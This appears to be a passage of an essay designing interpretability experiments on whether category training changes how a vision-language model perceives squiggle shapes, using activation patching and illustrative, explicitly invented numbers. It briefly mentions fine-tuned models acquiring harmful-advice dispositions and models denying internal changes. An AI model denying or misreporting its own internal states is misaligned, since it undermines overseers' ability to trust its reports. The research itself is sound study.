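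Every prompt starts with the same neutral words, followed by the pictures and then the question. To calculate the boundary ratio, the team divides the distance between the fourth and fifth amounts of bend by the average distance across the other six steps, then expresses the result relative to the same ratio in the untouched copy. The team measures it where the picture enters the language model and at the picture's positions in a middle layer chosen in advance.

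To measure d′, the team asks the model whether two squiggles are the same shape, varying their size and position so that it cannot answer by matching the pictures. For the self-report, the team asks, "Do these look like different kinds of thing to you?" The question contains neither the category names nor the word "now", so every copy can answer it.

The criterion needs some care. The same identical pairs serve as the comparison for pairs across the boundary and pairs within a category, and the usual measure can be rewritten as

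c = −z(F) − d′/2,

where F is the false-alarm rate. A gain in d′ therefore lowers c even if the model is no readier to call identical squiggles "different". The next table gives −z(F) instead, which is the distance of the criterion above the average evidence from identical pairs.

### What each copy should do

All the numbers in this table are invented, on the assumption that learning the categories changes the representation. Where a cell has two values, the first is for pairs across the boundary and the second for pairs within a category.

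| Copy | Ratio on entry | Ratio in middle layer | d′, training squiggles | Criterion | d′, unseen squiggles | "Different kinds" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 20% / 20% |
| Pictures only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.3 / 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 / 1.2 | 20% / 20% |
| Names, encoder frozen | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.8 / 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 / 1.1 | 75% / 25% |
| Categories | 1.30 | 1.50 | 2.2 / 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 / 1.2 | 85% / 25% |
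| Shuffled names | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 / 1.2 | 35% / 35% |
| Text only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 85% / 85% |

With 500 pairs of each kind, a d′ of 1 has a standard error of about 0.08, so differences of 0.1 between copies could easily be due to chance.

The text-only copy makes the claim as often as the categories copy does, but it is as likely to make it about two tobs as about a tob and a vek. It has learned to make the claim, and its criterion has shifted so far toward "different" that it gives that answer for half of all identical pairs, but it is no better at telling squiggles apart.

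Shuffled names help with the squiggles from training because the model can compare the names it has memorised. The gain is the same across the category boundary as within a category, and most of it disappears with unseen squiggles.

The most useful comparison is between the categories copy and the copy with the frozen encoder. At the boundary, d′ rises by 1.2 in the categories copy and by 0.8 in the frozen one, although the frozen copy's representation has hardly stretched. Two thirds of the improvement could therefore come from comparing names. This estimate is rough, since the two copies may have learned to use names differently. Transfer does not distinguish them, because both can name new squiggles.

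Real results would probably be less tidy. The ratio might rise to 1.5 in the categories copy but also to 1.4 in the pictures-only copy. Practice with the pictures would then explain most of the stretching, perhaps because the boundary lies where the model was already likely to improve. Training another copy with the boundary elsewhere would show whether the stretching moves with the boundary.

The ratio might instead stay at 1 while d′ rises to 2.2 for every pair. If the distances in the hidden states have grown evenly too, the model has given more weight to bend, and its report of two kinds of thing goes beyond the evidence. If the distances have not grown, the readout has improved.

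A third possible result is a ratio of 1.5 in the middle layer of both the categories copy and the frozen copy, with no stretch on entry. The language model would then have changed how it processes the pictures, while the encoder still represents them as before. That counts as a change in encoding under this test's rule, but the middle-layer states might just contain the learned names, so the team should check for those with the logit lens.

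### Putting the old states back

Even results like those in the table would not show that the stretched boundary caused the better discrimination or the report. To test whether it did, the team shows each pair of squiggles to both the untouched copy and the categories copy. At every layer, the team replaces the categories copy's states at the pictures' positions with the untouched copy's states for the same pictures. It does not replace the states at later positions. It then asks the two questions again.

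The effect of replacing states depends on their positions. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports that replacing only the state at the last position, which often works in text models, fails in vision-language models because visual information is spread over many positions. Replacing the states at the text positions changed at most 2 percent of answers in nine models. Replacing those at the image positions produced nearly the whole effect in the LLaVA family, but only 70 percent of it in Qwen2-VL.

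*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows why the layers matter too. Researchers gave a model a picture of random noise and inserted the text states from a run with the original picture. The model could then recover the correct answer, so the text states must have held enough visual information. In the ordinary exchange, the picture still competes with the inserted text states. If a team restored the squiggles' old states only in a late layer, the question's positions might already have received the relevant information from the new states. Replacement therefore has to start at the first layer.

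Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, ran a similar test on text models. At each layer, the model stores two vectors for each position, a key and a value, which later positions use to read earlier ones. Loos and Eberle swapped these vectors between the original and fine-tuned versions of three models, for 12 trained behaviours. Restoring the original vectors mostly removed habits such as answering in German and dispositions such as giving harmful advice, but skills such as converting words into phonetic symbols mostly survived.

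A model's claim to see squiggles in a new way might behave like one of those habits. Loos and Eberle found that much of the effect came from a few positions that were identical in every training example, including parts of the standing instructions and the chat-format markers. If the claim disappears when the team restores those positions but remains when the team restores the pictures, the model has probably learned to make the claim whatever picture it is shown.

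For the squiggles, it is better to replace the hidden states and let the trained copy compute its own keys and values from them than to exchange the stored vectors. Exchanging the vectors would also undo any change in how the trained copy prepares its states for later use, and such a change is closer to readout. Loos and Eberle warn that their models relied less on the stored vectors after full fine-tuning or training with larger updates, so the result may depend on how the team trains the copies.

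### Random replacements and four combinations

A drop in d′ might only mean that replacing the states has damaged the model. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), strong random noise at all the image positions was enough to reduce accuracy to chance. A random control therefore has to change the states by the same amount as the restoration does:

h(control) = h(new) + ‖h(old) − h(new)‖ · r,

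where r is a random direction of length 1. Random states may still be unlike anything the model normally produces, or may happen to disturb nothing it uses. A second control could use states from another training run of the categories copy, which are unfamiliar but should contain the same stretch. The team should also ask which squiggle is longer. If restoring the old states harms that judgement as much as the judgement of bend, the drop in d′ says little about the category.

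Suppose, again with invented numbers, that restoration lowers d′ at the boundary from 2.2 to 1.4, while both controls leave it at about 2.1. Then the new states contribute to discrimination, but d′ does not return to 1.0 because the trained copy can still name squiggles from the old states. The remaining combination is the untouched copy with the new states put into it.

| | Old readout | New readout |
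|---|---|---|
| Old picture states | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| New picture states | 1.5 | 2.2 |

The new states alone add 0.5, and the new readout alone adds 0.4. Together they add 1.2, so 0.3 of the gain appears only when the model has both.

Zhou (2026) used the same four combinations in *Same Targets, Different Computation* to test whether the later layers of a fine-tuned model depend on its earlier ones. In a model trained on mathematics, the new later layers raised the log-odds of the trained answer by 3.43 when given the base model's earlier states and by 3.28 when given their own. In five pairs of base and instruction-trained models, the averages were 0.76 and 2.44, so those later layers depended much more on the states they had been trained with.

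Zhou then taught models to give identical responses either to ordinary instructions or to made-up codes. The codes increased this dependence by 5.56 in Qwen3-4B and by 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. Since "tob" and "vek" are also made up, the joint part of the gain could be large for squiggles too. The increase in Qwen3-4B ranged from 3.1 to 9.5 across three runs that differed only in random seed, which is a good reason to train every copy several times.

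### A report that survives

After restoration, all the information the trained copy gets from the pictures comes from states that the untouched copy produced. If the trained copy still outputs "different kinds" as often as before, that output did not depend on the changed states. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the general rule that when a replacement leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was somewhere else. Here it could be in the learned names, a habit acquired from text, or the new readout.

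However, a report may have two causes, each sufficient on its own. Loos and Eberle found that step-by-step reasoning in Llama survived with either the original stored vectors or the original weights. Putting the new picture states into the untouched copy tests whether those states are sufficient. If that copy then starts to output "different kinds", the new states can produce the report, even though the trained copy can also produce it another way.

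If the report reverts, the team should also check the model's naming. Suppose the restored copy still names 95 percent of squiggles correctly, but the share of boundary pairs it calls "different kinds" falls from 85 to 40 percent. The report has then followed the stretched representation more closely than the names. If naming accuracy also falls sharply, the report may have depended on the names all along. In either case, the report depends on the changed states, but the model might still be describing the squiggles and not its own processing.

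### Three hard cases

The next table compares a report that depends on the changed representation with three cases that are easy to confuse with it. For pairs across the boundary, the arrows show the effect of restoring the old picture states. The numbers are invented.

| Case | Boundary ratio before restoration | d′ | "Different kinds" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report depends on the change | 1.50 | 2.2 → 1.4 | 85% → 40% |
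| Changed representation, no report | 1.50 | 2.2 → 1.4 | 5% → 5% |
| True report learned from text | 1.50 | 2.2 → 1.4 | 85% → 85% |
| Changed but unused representation | 1.50 | 2.2 → 2.2 | 85% → 85% |

The experiments with concept injection suggest that a model that has changed may deny it. In that case, one-word answers won't show whether the new states had any influence, so the team should compare the log-odds of "yes" before and after restoration. If they fall from −1 to −3, the answer is "no" both times, but the new states had made "yes" more likely.

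A report can be true even if the model learned it from text. Suppose the team trains one copy on both the categories and the written claims, and the claims explain the rule about bend. The copy reports that a tob and a vek look like different kinds of thing, and its representation has stretched. But it would report the same without the stretch, so the report is right by coincidence. The team can check this by training another copy on the categories and on text claiming that squiggles look just as they always did. If that copy reports no difference even though its states have stretched just as much, the reports come from the text.

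*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes a change that does not account for better performance. Researchers took one geometric feature of a fine-tuned model's states and inserted it into the base model. This raised the base model's accuracy only from 36.3 to 37.3 percent, while inserting a small set of other differences between the two models raised it to 73.0 percent. In some tests, 16 directions were enough to recover more than 90 percent of the fine-tuned model's performance. The feature a researcher chooses to measure may therefore be a by-product of training.

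This matters for the squiggles even when a full restoration lowers d′, because the old states differ from the new ones in many ways besides the stretch. A narrower test would restore only each squiggle's position along the direction for bend and leave everything else as it was after training. If d′ falls much less than it does in the full restoration, most of the full restoration's effect came from reversing some other change in the states.

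### Conscious experience

Even if a model matched every prediction and its report reverted when expected, the results would not directly show whether the model has any conscious experience when it processes a squiggle. Siegel's argument begins with a difference in what it is like to see the trees, but this design measures only processing and answers.

A short computer program could also pass. It would measure the bend of two squiggles, stretch the scale around the boundary, and print "these look like different kinds of thing" whenever the results were far enough apart. Restoring the unstretched scale would make the program worse at telling squiggles apart and change what it printed. Few people would conclude that the program had experiences. Failing the test would not show that a model lacked them either, since the chick sorters presumably have experiences and still cannot say what has changed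 in their attention.

Whether the categories copy has undergone "perceptual learning" depends partly on the definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the subject, some researchers define it by improved performance, such as greater sensitivity, while some philosophers, including Connolly, require a change in what the experience is like. A model could meet the performance standard, but by the philosophers' definition, nobody could tell from these results whether the model had learned to perceive anything.
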